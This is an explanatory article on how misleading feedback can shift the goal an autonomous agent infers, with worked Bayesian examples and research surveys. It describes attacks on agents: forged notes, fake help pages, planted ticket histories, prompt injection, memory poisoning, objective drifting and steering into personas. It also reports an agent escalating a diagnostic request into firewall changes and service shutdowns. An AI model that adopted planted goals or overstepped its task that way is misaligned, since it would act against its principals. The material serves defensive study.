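# How adversarial feedback can steer the goal an autonomous agent infers

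## Background: agents that work out their goal from what happens

An autonomous agent is a computer program that pursues a goal over many steps, choosing each action based on what it has observed so far. Some agents get their whole goal from a programmer at the start, while others start with part of it and work out the rest while running, from rewards, test results, corrections and other people's choices. Feedback is anything an agent treats as evidence about its goal, and goal inference is the process of forming beliefs about the goal from feedback. The agent's principal is the person or organisation whose goal it ought to serve. Feedback often comes from a source other than the principal, such as a customer, a website or another program. It is adversarial when its source chooses it to move the agent's beliefs towards a goal that the principal does not hold.

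Many of today's agents run on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to continue the text it is given. The model reads a request, calls tools such as a web browser or a payment system, reads the results and picks the next step. *Learning from Environmental Feedback* (2026) describes this as a closed loop of observing, acting, processing feedback and adapting, in which the agent sees only part of its surroundings and has to infer the rest. Saying that such an agent "believes" a claim is shorthand for saying that it acts as though the claim were probable.

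### States, actions and rewards

The usual mathematical description of an agent's situation is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) formally defines its five parts. A state is everything about the present situation that affects what happens next. An action is something the agent can do in a state. Transition probabilities give the chance of each next state after each action. The reward function expresses the goal by assigning numbers to states or actions, with higher numbers for better ones. A discount factor sets how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state, and the best policy collects the most reward on average.

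In this invented example, an agent handles refunds for a shop. A customer requests a refund of a certain sum, and the ticket starts in the state "unchecked". The agent can pay that sum at once, or it can open the order record, which moves the ticket to "checked", and then pay what the record shows. The refund is always correct if the agent pays from "checked", but only 70% of the time if it pays from "unchecked". Under the shop's goal, a correct refund earns +10, a wrong one −20 and every action −1, and later rewards count as much as immediate ones. Paying at once earns an average of −1 + 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 0, while checking first earns −2 + 10 = 8, so the best policy is to check and then pay.

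Changing only the goal can change the best policy. With the same customers, records and payment system, a shop that cares only about speed might give +10 for any closed ticket and −1 for every action. Paying at once then earns 9 and checking first earns 8, so the best policy is now to pay at once.

An agent that does not know which of these goals applies in its shop could watch an experienced clerk. If the clerk opens the record every time, the careful goal explains the behaviour better than the fast one. Inferring which goal would have led a planner to behave as observed is called inverse planning. The conclusion is never certain, because a clerk whose bonus depends on the number of records opened would behave the same way.

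### Why the goal has to be inferred

In practice, agents receive goals instead of detailed procedures, and Dykstra (2026) argues in *Accountable partial understanding* that those goals are not complete specifications. For example, a security agent told to reduce the volume of alerts might suppress noisy signals that the operators needed. Such failures can happen without an attacker. *Taming OpenClaw* (2026), a security analysis of language-model agents, describes a basic diagnostic request that escalated until the agent changed the firewall and shut down services. Each tool call was defensible on its own, but the sequence ended in a complete system outage.

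Often the missing part of the goal is a trade-off that people make easily but cannot state. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Abbeel and Ng, uses the standard example of driving. A driver balances several wishes at once, and it is hard to write a reward function that specifies exactly how much of one to give up for another, but easier to watch the driver. Other settings have no stated objective at all. In ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a set of puzzle games, the player has to discover what counts as winning.

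An agent that infers the goal of a clerk or driver can adapt to change better than one that copies their actions. Arora and Doshi, following the computer scientist Stuart Russell, note that even slight changes in the environment can make a learned policy unusable, while the reward function still applies. If the shop moves its order records to new software, copying the clerk's clicks no longer works, but an agent that inferred "correct refunds matter more than fast ones" can look for another way to check.

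### Where the method came from

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) looks for the rewards that would explain observed behaviour, whereas reinforcement learning looks for good behaviour given the rewards. Lecture slides from McGill University trace the problem to 1964, when the engineer Rudolf Kalman posed "inverse optimal control" and solved it for systems with a single input. *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (Russell, 1998) brought it into machine learning, where it took the name IRL. In 2000, Andrew Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* characterised all the reward functions that make a given policy optimal and offered three algorithms for picking one. Choosing is still difficult because a great many reward functions fit the same behaviour, including one that gives zero for everything. Ng and Russell's rule of thumb was to prefer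 the reward function that most sharply separates the observed policy from its rivals. In 2007, instead of picking a single reward function, Ramachandran and Amir combined prior knowledge with the expert's actions to produce probabilities over reward functions.

Cognitive scientists came to the same calculation by studying how people interpret one another's actions. In *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe took the term "inverse planning" from an analogy with vision, which researchers often describe as graphics run backwards. In one of their experiments, sixteen people watched an animated mouse run to a piece of cheese. The experimenters had told them that the mouse takes a more or less direct path, but in one condition it kept passing through the same unmarked spot on the way. The viewers at first predicted a direct run from a new starting point, but with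 each clip they grew more confident that the mouse would detour through the spot. Four clips were enough to shift their predictions away from what they had been told, so someone with an interest in the outcome could influence viewers' predictions by choosing the clips.

In a larger study by the same group, *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009), sixteen people watched 99 short animations of a dot moving through a maze with three lettered destinations, and rated how likely each destination was to be the dot's goal. The best inverse-planning model, which allowed the dot to change its goal along the way, correlated with people's answers at 0.97. This is slightly weaker evidence for the theory than it appears, because a crude rule that used only the dot's latest move reached 0.96. But when the latest moves were ambiguous and the earlier route was not, people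 used the whole route, as inverse planning predicts and the crude rule does not.

In one comparison in that study, people watched a dot move around a wall. When the wall was solid, they thought destination B quite possible. When the wall had a gap that offered a shorter way to B, they thought B much less likely, even though the dot took the same path, because a dot heading for B would have gone through the gap. So someone can change an inferred goal by changing the surroundings, or what the observer believes about them, without forging any behaviour.

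### Three beliefs an attacker can change

The refund agent now serves the careful shop. An attacker who wants it to pay an inflated sum without opening the record has at least three ways to make it do so.

- **Beliefs about facts.** A forged note on the ticket says that a colleague has already checked the sum. The agent takes the state to be "checked", where payment is correct and earns 9.
- **Beliefs about which actions work.** A false help page warns that opening a record locks the ticket for hours. If the agent now puts the cost of that step at 10 instead of 1, checking first earns −10 − 1 + 10 = −1, and paying at once, at 0, is better.
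- **Beliefs about the goal.** The attacker plants a run of old tickets in which clerks pay at once and managers praise them. The agent concludes that the shop holds the fast goal, under which paying at once earns 9 against 8.

The planning is sound in all three cases and the payment is identical, so a log of payments would not reveal which belief had moved. The remedies differ, though. The order system can settle whether anyone checked the sum, and a trial on a dummy ticket can settle whether opening a record locks it. What the shop wants is not written in any part of the world that the agent can inspect independently of the shop. A false goal also travels further. The forged note spoils one ticket, whereas the wrong goal affects every later ticket and any new task to which the agent carries it, for the same reason that made goals worth inferring in the first place. (The false help page can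 do lasting damage too, since an agent that believes it has little reason to open a record and find out.)

*Beyond Instruction Override* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on language-model agents, uses a finer division for testing, with separate categories for beliefs about the objective, the rule for choosing actions, the consequences of actions, the available actions, the meaning of observations and the current state. Its worked case is also an inflated refund. A claim that any refund under $1,074.99 will trigger a chargeback, in which the customer's bank reverses the original payment, attacks the belief about consequences, even though the amount is what eventually changes. Beliefs about the meaning of observations and the current state fall under facts, while beliefs about consequences and available actions fall under what works. The rule for choosing actions is harder to place, because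 "Always pay what the customer names" may be just a working method or may be a strong hint about what the shop values, and an agent that infers its goal could reasonably treat it as both.

Other experiments target one belief at a time. In *Under the Influence* (2026), a second language model advises an agent that is navigating websites, merging code or shopping for the best deal. The adviser has access to the best solution, and in the malicious version it steers the agent away from that solution or towards the worst one. The agent's task stays the same, and the advice targets its beliefs about which choice achieves that task. In *AgentLAB*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) target the goal itself with an attack they call objective drifting. A shopping agent has instructions to favour cheaper products, and the attacker places text in product descriptions and search results that promotes other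 aims, such as brand loyalty. Each piece of text looks harmless alone, but the attack relies on many of them accumulating over a long session.

### Commands and misleading evidence

Most security research on these agents concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker places hostile text where a model will read it. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) distinguishes direct injection, through a channel such as the user's message, from indirect injection, through a web page, email or tool result that the agent reads later. Both work because the model cannot reliably tell authoritative instructions from untrusted content.

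The simplest injection is a command to do X. It succeeds if the agent obeys, even if the agent's estimate of what its principal wants does not change. Misleading evidence indicates that the principal wants X, so the agent updates its estimate of the goal and then does X without being ordered to. Refusing every order from a web page would therefore not be a complete defence, because the agent would still have to read web pages for information, which can include misleading evidence about what its principal prefers.

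An attack's grammar does not reliably show whether it targets the agent's goal or its understanding of the facts. *Beyond Instruction Override* gives the example of an imperative that tells the agent how to read a displayed price, which targets the meaning of an observation. It also notes that an attacker can state an objective without an imperative. A filter that looks for orders would therefore catch some attacks on facts and miss some attacks on the goal. The distinction is even less clear when an agent infers its goal, because an order is also evidence about what its principal wants. If the agent thinks the order "refund more" may come from its principal, the order suggests that the principal values generosity.

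Real attacks mix the two. In AgentLAB, the strategies behind objective drifting include overriding the user's preferences, claiming authority and redefining the task. The benchmark also has a memory-poisoning attack, which plants invented user preferences in an agent's long-term memory. The agent later retrieves them as if its principal had expressed them. Dykstra also separates attacks on intent from attacks on evidence and expects campaigns to combine them. Dykstra's "evidence" is broader than evidence about the goal, and means the summaries, logs and test results that people and systems use to judge whether an action is safe.

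### A subject without a literature of its own

Research on how adversarial feedback steers an inferred goal is scattered over several fields that use different terms. The encyclopedia entry *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* lists intent recognition, inverse optimal control and plan recognition as synonyms for inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). IRL research provides the mathematics of inference but usually assumes its data are reliable. In Arora and Doshi's formal definition, for example, the learner observes every demonstration perfectly. Security research focuses on attackers, but according to *Beyond Instruction Override* its benchmarks mostly use instructions that state the attacker's objective outright, which leaves inference from misleading evidence largely untested. Studies of reward poisoning, in which an attacker alters the rewards that a learner observes, are also relevant, as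 is work on assistance games, which model a person and a machine that both serve the person's goal although only the person knows it.

Three questions connect this material. The first is how feedback steers the goal an agent infers, and how much false feedback it takes to move that goal a given distance. The second is which priors, the probabilities an agent gives to goals before any feedback arrives, limit the effect of false feedback without also making the agent ignore honest correction. The third is what the theory of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) implies for design. Where there is a proof that a body of feedback cannot separate two goals, a better algorithm will not separate them either, so the designer has to find a different kind of feedback or restrict what the agent may do while its goal is uncertain.

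## Writing the agent's goal inference as a probability model

Suppose a travel-booking agent has a new user who wants either cheap flights (goal C) or fast ones (goal F) and has not told it which. To learn the goal from what the user does, the agent needs five things:

1. **A list of candidate goals.** Here there are only C and F.
2. **A prior.** Most earlier users looked for low fares, so the designer sets odds of 9 to 1 for C. The probability of F is then 0.10.
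3. **A likelihood for each kind of feedback.** This is the probability that the user would give that feedback if C were the goal, and the same for F.
4. **An update.** The agent combines the prior with the likelihoods to get new probabilities.
5. **A plan.** The agent picks the booking with the highest value on average, weighting each goal by its probability.

The designer uses judgement to choose the list of candidate goals, the prior and the likelihoods, and most mistakes start with those choices. The update and the plan then follow by arithmetic.

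### Bayes' rule and the first update

The update follows Bayes' rule, which is simplest when written with odds:

odds of F after the feedback = odds of F before × P(feedback if F) ÷ P(feedback if C)

Feedback changes the odds between the two goals only through the ratio of its likelihoods under them. Feedback that is equally probable under both goals does not change the odds, however emphatic it is.

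The likelihoods need a model of how the user chooses. If the agent assumed a user who never errs, one choice of a fast flight would prove F, and one slip of the finger would make the agent certain of the wrong goal. Most researchers use a softer assumption, that the user is Boltzmann-rational:

P(option if goal) = exp(β × value of that option) ÷ sum of exp(β × value) over all the options

The goal determines the value of each option. When β is 0, the user picks at random, and as β grows, the user picks the best option more reliably. Economists call this formula the multinomial logit model. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, derive it by assuming that a person settles for "good enough" choices, which on average fall short of the best by no more than a fixed amount. Of all the choice patterns that fit this description, the Boltzmann formula adds the fewest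 assumptions.

In the running example, each piece of feedback is a choice between a cheap, slow flight and an expensive, fast one. A flight is worth 1 if it fits the goal and 0 otherwise, and β is 2. Suppose the user picks the fast flight. The probability of that choice is e² ÷ (e² + 1) = 7.39 ÷ 8.39 = 0.881 under F and 1 ÷ 8.39 = 0.119 under C. The choice multiplies the odds of F by 0.881 ÷ 0.119 = 7.39, from 1/9 (0.111) to 0.821, which raises the probability of F from 0.10 to 0.45.

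The agent still books the cheap flight next time, because that flight is worth 0.55 on average and the fast one is worth 0.45. Someone who watched only the agent's bookings would see no change, even though the probability of F has more than quadrupled.

The result depends on β as heavily as on the prior. The same choice would raise F to only 0.23 with β at 1, but to 0.86 with β at 4. A designer who has records of people pursuing known goals can estimate β from them. For a system that guesses where a cursor is heading, *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (2026) calibrated a model of a noisy but purposeful user on 1,968 recorded movements with known targets. Without such records β is a guess, and Jeon and colleagues warn that an agent with a wrong model of the person may infer a worse reward function than a designer could have written by hand.

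### What the other options were

The sum in the Boltzmann formula runs over everything the user could have picked, so the strength of the evidence depends on the flights the user turned down. A booking site can therefore change how strongly a sincere choice supports a goal just by changing which flights it lists. Suppose the site lists one fast flight and four cheap ones. A user with goal F picks the fast flight with probability 0.649, and a user with goal C does so with probability 0.033. The choice multiplies the odds of F by 19.8 and raises its probability to 0.69. If the site lists four fast flights and one cheap one, picking a particular fast flight multiplies the odds of F by only 2.75 and raises its probability to 0.23.

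The sum is often the hardest part to compute, but Wantlin, Zheng and Eysenbach (2026) show in *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference* what goes wrong without it. Almost any behaviour scores well on an easy goal, so a high score is weak evidence that someone was pursuing that goal. The sum corrects for this. They prove that one established way of inferring tasks from demonstrations, which leaves out the correction, systematically misidentifies what the demonstrator was doing.

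A second difficulty is that the agent may not know what options the person was choosing from. It can see the listed flights on the screen, but it has no list of the things the person might have said or done instead. Jeon and colleagues call such a set of options implicit, and note that an agent that gets the set wrong may draw worse conclusions about the reward.

### A likelihood for each kind of feedback

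The main idea of Jeon and colleagues is that a designer can treat much feedback as a choice, even when it doesn't look like one, by specifying what else the person could have done and which behaviour of the agent each option stands for. They call this mapping from options to behaviours the grounding. For instance, pressing an off switch is a choice between stopping the robot and leaving it alone. "Off" stands for whatever the robot has done so far followed by nothing, and "leave it alone" stands for the rest of its planned course. The press then indicates that the person preferred the first to the second.

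The table applies this to the booking agent, with β still at 2. Booking no flight is worth 0 under either goal, and only the fast flight is nonstop.

| Feedback from the user | What else the user could have done | What the options stand for | Odds of F multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Choice:** picks the fast flight | Pick the cheap one | The flights themselves | 7.39 |
| **Correction:** changes the agent's cheap booking to the fast flight | Leave the booking alone | The booking that results | 7.39 |
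| **Cancellation:** stops the agent as it books the cheap flight | Let it go ahead | No flight, or the cheap flight | 4.19 |
| **Disapproval:** gives a thumbs-down to the cheap booking, having expected the fast one | Give a thumbs-up | Down: the booking expected. Up: the booking made | 7.39 |
| **Statement:** "No stops, please" | Say "Under $200" or "Either is fine" | The flights that fit each sentence, equally weighted | 7.39 |
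| **Statement:** "Either is fine" | Say one of the other two | As above | 1 |
| **Scalar reward:** the cheap booking scores 0 on a scale from 0 to 1 | Not applicable | A reading of the booking's true value, with a typical error of 0.5 | 7.39 |

Most of the factors agree because the invented values are simple, but the assumptions behind them differ. The correction here has only two options, whereas the options for someone pushing a moving robot arm are all the pushes they could have given, and the grounding has to specify how one push changes the rest of the arm's path. The cancellation is weaker evidence than the correction because it only shows that the user did not want the cheap flight. A user with goal F cancels only half the time, because having no flight is worth as little to them as having the wrong one.

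Disapproval depends on the user's expectations, which the agent cannot see. Jeon and colleagues cite experiments in which people rewarded or punished a learner for doing better or worse than they had expected. If the user had expected the cheap flight, a thumbs-down would have a probability of one half under both goals and would give the agent no information about which one the user has. An agent that is wrong about the user's expectations will therefore misread honest approval.

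To interpret a statement, the agent must consider what the user could have said instead. A robot that never moves would obey "Do not go into the water", but a person who wanted it to stay still would have said so. Modeling the instruction as a choice among several possible instructions captures this inference, which linguists call pragmatic reasoning.

People also leave evidence without meaning to. A carpet that nobody has stepped on suggests that the household walks around it, and a travel account full of budget tickets suggests goal C. Anyone who can arrange the carpet or add tickets to the account can plant that evidence.

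If several pieces of feedback are independent given the goal, their factors multiply, and each kind can have its own β. If the user picks the fast flight and on another day cancels a cheap booking, the odds of F grow by a factor of 7.39 × 4.19 ≈ 31. The probability of F reaches 0.77, and the agent starts booking fast flights. This calculation relies heavily on the independence assumption. It gives two signals full weight even when both come from one bad mood or from one attacker repeating false feedback.

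The cooking robot in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) combines what a person says and does less formally. For example, a person might say "I want a quick Italian dinner" and start boiling water. A language model lists dishes that fit both and scores each one. The robot asks a question, such as whether the sauce should be red or white, when its uncertainty about the dish is high enough to justify interrupting.

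### When there are too many goals to list

With two goals the calculation can be done by hand, and a computer can update a few hundred in the same way. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) uses a richer version of the booking problem. The user has a hidden preference, on a five-point scale from dislike to like, for each of four features: price, duration, number of stops and departure time. That gives at most 625 possible goals. In each of five rounds, an assistant recommends one of three flights, sees which one the user prefers and updates its beliefs.

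The trade-off between money and time is continuous, though, and C and F are only two points on it. In *Agentic-Priors*, Arcanjo, Li and Stein (2026) ask a language model how much a particular traveller would pay to save an hour, and use the answer as the centre of a bell-shaped prior. They then update the estimate from the traveller's choices, using Bayes' rule and the logit formula. Across seven sets of real survey and travel data, this prior predicted people's choices 5 to 40 percentage points better than an uninformative one before the agent had seen any choices. Updating the prior was also up to 18 points more accurate than showing a language model the past choices and asking it to predict the next one. The language model's stated ranges were too narrow. They had to be about 16 times wider before the choices could shift them properly, and Arcanjo and colleagues set the width by hand.

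No computer can check every possible reward function over many states, so programs sample them. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown, Cui and Niekum, 2019) gives a compact version of this method, which is called Markov chain Monte Carlo. The program starts from one reward function, makes a small random change, and accepts or rejects the change according to how much better or worse the new function explains the demonstrations. After many steps, it has visited reward functions roughly in proportion to their probability. Sampling takes a lot of computation because, to find the likelihood of an action under each candidate goal, the program has to work out how good every available action would have been for someone with that goal. To show why one best guess is not enough, the paper gives the example of a person who puts a vase in the middle of a table. The person may want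 the vase in the centre, anywhere on the table, or above a particular cup.

An agent that works alongside a person has to update its guesses about the person's goal as feedback arrives, and the goal may change halfway. A particle filter does this by keeping a small set of guesses, each with a weight, and adjusting the weights after every observation. Fu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks*, built one for a robot arm that a person steers with a joystick. A language model reads a description of the scene many times, each time proposing goals such as opening the oven, and the share of proposals that name a goal becomes that goal's starting weight. The program then compares the joystick movement with the movement the robot would make for each goal, and raises the weight of the goals that match best. Eleven of the twelve people who tried it preferred it to the three alternatives.

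Two of its safeguards would suit an agent that someone may be trying to mislead. First, no goal's weight can exceed 0.95, which keeps the odds at 19 to 1 or lower, so later evidence can always overturn an early conclusion. Second, the robot stops helping if the person's movement fits none of the goals. Without this check, the probabilities would still add up to 1, so if the user's real goal were missing from the list, the nearest wrong goal would look certain. The language model's role is less reassuring, because it writes both the list and the prior after reading about its surroundings, so whoever controls the surroundings has some control over which goals the robot considers.

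### Language models as part of the calculation

A language model can also supply the likelihoods. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham, 2025) tests this with a scenario in which someone leaves an open Chinese restaurant, walks far enough to see that the Japanese one is closed, and comes back to eat Chinese food. This suggests that the person likes Japanese food best and Chinese second. The researchers had GPT-4o estimate how probable each move would be under each of twenty hypotheses, and did the Bayesian arithmetic outside the model. This gave the right hypothesis a probability of 48.4%, compared with 1.2% when GPT-4o estimated the hypotheses' probabilities directly. GPT-4o is an old model, so the size of that gap may not carry over to current ones.

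Other methods divide the work differently between the language model and conventional programs. In *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025), the language model also decides which hidden variables to include, such as what the person believes about the scene. In *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025), it writes a formal description of the world and the person, and a conventional program does the inference with a Boltzmann likelihood. In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues, 2026), a language model replaces the planner. A robot builds a block structure with a human partner but cannot see the partner's target. The language model predicts what the partner would do under each possible target and compares the predictions with what the partner did, which avoids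 solving a planning problem for every target.

The most complete recent example is *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025), in which a robot arm learns household tasks from one to three demonstrations. Suppose a person puts a mug on a coaster. The system first turns the camera images into a list of objects and their positions. A vision-language model, which processes both images and text, then generates a set of short programs, each representing a possible intention: put the mug down anywhere, put it on the coaster, or put it on the coaster and keep it upright on the way. The system discards any program that the demonstration doesn't satisfy.

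For each remaining program, a planner finds other ways the person could have achieved that intention in the same scene. This step makes the method inverse planning and not just pattern matching, because a detour is evidence of an extra aim only if a more direct route was open. One Boltzmann formula scores the person's overall strategy against the alternatives, and another scores the movements within it. The scoring also favours more specific intentions when the demonstration fits them. For example, few of the ways to get a mug onto a coaster happen to keep it upright throughout, so a demonstration that does so favours the narrower intention. The vision-language model receives the scores as weights, along with notes on what failed, and revises the pool. After several rounds, the robot takes the top program and uses it to make a new plan in a new room with new objects.

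On two-dimensional puzzles about where objects should go, the system succeeded 59% of the time after three demonstrations, compared with 22% for the same vision-language model without the planner's scores. On the real robot, it recovered the right intention in three of four long tasks from a single demonstration. After three demonstrations, its plans achieved the person's aim in 57% of new scenes, but only 10% when the scoring was removed. Four tasks is a small sample, but the difference between results with and without scoring is large enough to suggest that the likelihood accounted for most of the system's success.

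Zandonati and colleagues acknowledge that the weights are not true probabilities. They compare only the programs that the vision-language model wrote. The system then discards the weights and acts only on the highest-weighted program. A booking agent built this way that gave cheap flights a weight of 0.55 and another goal 0.45 would act as if cheap flights were certainly the goal.

### Where inverse planning does not apply

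Inverse planning applies only when someone chose the feedback, and nobody chose it in the last row of the table. An automatic score came out at 0, and the agent used ordinary estimation, treating the score as a measurement with some error, like a reading from an imprecise thermometer. The factor of 7.39 comes from the size of that error, and the calculation involves no β and no options the user turned down.

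Many learning agents do not estimate a goal. Brown and colleagues discuss TAMER and COACH, two well-known methods of learning from human feedback. TAMER treats a person's feedback as plain reward, while COACH assumes that people judge each action against the learner's current behaviour. Under both methods, the agent looks for behaviour that earns good feedback and does not actively infer the reward function, which limits how well it handles new situations. An attacker who corrupts the feedback changes what such an agent does without giving it a false belief about what anyone wants.

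How the agent interprets feedback can matter more than the feedback itself. Suppose the user gives a thumbs-up to a cheap booking. If the agent treats this as a measurement, a score of 1 with a typical error of 0.5, the probability of F falls from 0.10 to 0.015. If the agent treats it as coming from a person who already expected a cheap flight, the probability stays at 0.10. The evidence on how people give praise supports the second reading when a person pressed the button. If a program pressed it whenever a booking went through, neither reading is right, and the signal carries no information about the goal.

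A numerical reward can still come indirectly from a planner. Jeon and colleagues treat a designer's scoring rule as a choice among the available rules, made because it led to good behaviour in the situations the designer tested. The agent then infers what the designer wanted and stays uncertain about situations the designer never tried.

Some purposeful behaviour does not involve much planning either. A user who books the same Monday flight every week may be following a routine that made sense in an earlier job. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) offers an alternative for such cases, in which a language model writes small programs that describe what the person does and Bayesian updating selects among them. This method can predict the next booking well without determining what the user wants.

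Even when a planner chose the reward, that planner may not be the user. Suppose an airline carefully chooses to offer 500 loyalty points for taking its fast flight. Inverse planning applied to the offer would correctly recover the airline's goal. If the agent treats the points as if the user had awarded them, the probability of F rises, and adjusting β cannot correct this mistake because the likelihood describes the wrong source.

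## Checking whether language-model agents infer goals this way

The booking agent applied Bayes' rule because its designer programmed it to. An agent built on a language model usually has no written-out prior or likelihoods. Anything it infers about a goal, it infers in-context, from what it reads while running, with no change to its weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Experiments therefore have to test whether the probability model describes such an agent. Honest feedback comes first, because the effect of misleading feedback is hard to interpret without knowing how the same agents behave when nobody is attacking them.

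### Learning from reward alone

If a model infers anything from rewards, rewards should at least change what it does. *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners* (Monea, Bosselut and colleagues, 2024) tested this on five text-classification tasks, telling the model only whether each answer was right. In one task, Banking77, the model assigns a bank customer's question to one of 77 categories. The question, the model's choice and whether it was right can then go into the prompt for later questions, a method called in-context reinforcement learning. Over 10,000 questions, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, rose from 6.2% to 72.2%, even though the only correct answers it saw were ones it had guessed itself.

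The gains depended on the verdicts. When the researchers removed them, or swapped "right" and "wrong", accuracy barely rose above its starting point, so exposure to the way bank customers write does not by itself explain the gains. They also replaced the category names with meaningless labels such as "label5", so the model had to learn what each label stood for. On a task with 150 labels, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy still rose from 0.8% to 27.6%.

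The models learned much less from mistakes than from correct guesses. If all 77 categories are equally likely, "right" leaves one possibility, while "wrong" still leaves 76. A Bayesian learner would therefore gain little from a wrong guess, but remembering it would do no harm on average. These models, however, hardly learned when every wrong guess stayed in the prompt, and they did best when shown only their successes. The system that learned to sort bank questions was therefore a model plus a filter written by people. Monea and colleagues suggest that models may need to reason explicitly about their errors, which these models did not do before answering.

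Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Is Enough*, dropped the filter. Their model attempts a task, receives a number labelled "Reward" but no advice in words, and tries again with all its earlier attempts and their rewards in the prompt. One task was the Game of 24, which involves combining four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. Within 50 attempts, GPT-4.1 solved 90% of 100 puzzles this way. Sampling many answers and keeping the best one solved 49%, even though that method picked the best with a true answer-checker, which the reward method did not have. Two methods in which the model writes comments on its own work solved 47% and 44%.

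The advantage was smaller elsewhere. On ScienceWorld, a set of 30 simulated science experiments played through text, the reward method beat the alternatives by about 20%. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, it raised Qwen3-32B's score from 22.5% to 46.7%, but one of the comment-writing methods reached 43.3%. Performance dropped when the researchers set all the rewards to zero or when they showed the model only its last three attempts.

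These experiments show that models respond to rewards, but they are weak evidence about whether models infer goals from them, because the prompt states the task. When a model already knows it has to make 24, it uses the reward to find a better answer. The reward in that game was also GPT-4.1's own estimate, from 0 to 3, of whether 24 could still be reached, so it could not reveal a goal the model did not already have.

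Another test by Song and colleagues comes closer to showing this kind of inference. A model wrote abstracts for papers published after its training data ended, and the reward measured how much of the real abstract it had recovered. Its scores kept rising over 200 attempts, while the other methods levelled off. The model could not have remembered those abstracts, so it must have got some information about them from the scores. But a learner can repeat whatever scored well without forming any belief about the goal behind the scores.

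### A formula for changing beliefs

A sharper test is to predict how far each piece of evidence should move the model. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) made such predictions for personas, the consistent characters a model can adopt. They used five sets of 1,000 questions, one each for psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. Each question asks whether the model would make a given statement. "Yes" fits the persona for half the statements and "no" for the other half, so a model cannot match the persona by always answering yes.

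The researchers filled the prompt with up to 128 questions already answered in character, asked a new one, and recorded the probability the model assigned to the in-character answer. They treated this probability as the model's belief in the persona rather than in its ordinary character. The probability started low because developers train models away from such answers.

They also used activation steering, which changes the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. They subtracted the average activations for out-of-character answers from the average for in-character ones. Adding a multiple of that difference to the activations while the model runs pushes it towards the persona without adding anything to the prompt.

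Their formula combines the two influences:

log odds of the persona = b + γ × N^(1−α) + a × m

Here b is the logarithm of the prior odds, and N is the number of examples in the prompt. γ sets how strongly examples count, and α sets how quickly additional ones count for less. The strength of the steering applied to the activations is m, and a converts it into log odds. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the first two terms have the same form as the booking agent's odds rule. Steering adds the same amount whatever the prompt contains, which is why Bigelow and colleagues describe it as a change to the prior.

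Plain Bayes would use N instead of N^(1−α). Every example in the prompt fits the persona equally well, so if the examples are independent, each should add the same amount to the log odds. Earlier studies had found that language models do not gain from examples at this steady rate. Bigelow and colleagues therefore assumed that the contribution of the nth example shrinks in proportion to 1/n^α, with α between 0 and 1. The sum of N such contributions grows roughly as N^(1−α), which becomes N, as in plain Bayes, when α is 0.

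Suppose the booking agent starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 against the user wanting fast flights, which is a log odds of −6.9. Under plain Bayes, each choice of a fast flight multiplies the odds by 7.39, adding 2 to the log odds, so the fourth choice makes fast flights the more likely goal. If α is 0.5, it takes twelve choices. The first still adds 2, but the second adds only 0.83 and the hundredth 0.10. The gap is wider when the prior is stronger. At starting odds of a million to one against, plain Bayes needs seven choices and the discounted version needs 48.

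Discounting later examples can be reasonable, since they often repeat what earlier ones established. But Bigelow and colleagues chose the value of α that best fitted the models' behaviour, rather than deriving it from any belief about repetition. The formula therefore describes what these models do, without showing whether the discounting is justified.

The formula also predicts where behaviour flips. The persona becomes the likelier character when the log odds cross zero, which happens at

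N* = [−(b + a × m) ÷ γ]^(1/(1−α))

Probability follows an S-shaped curve as the log odds rise, so answers change little at first, then quickly around N*, and then level off. The researchers saw this pattern. Steering towards the persona moved the curve to the left, so fewer examples were enough, and steering away moved it to the right.

To test the fit, they estimated a, b, γ and α from most of the steering strengths and predicted behaviour at the rest. For Llama-3.1-8B, predicted and actual probabilities correlated at 0.98 on average across the five personas, and predicted and actual flip points at 0.97. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the correlations were 0.98 for probabilities and 0.91 for flip points, and for Gemma-2-9B both were 0.97. The formula fitted a 70-billion-parameter Llama model equally well, although that model adopted the personas after only a few examples.

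Correlations this high show that the formula has the right shape, but the test was fairly easy. The held-out cases were new steering strengths for personas whose constants the researchers had already estimated, so the test did not involve predicting how a model would respond to a new persona. The formula also fits average behaviour better than individual responses, which matters to an assessor judging a single session. For four concepts that were initially more plausible to the models, the correlation fell to 0.87. Steering also follows the formula only within a limited range, and when it is too strong, the answers drift towards chance.

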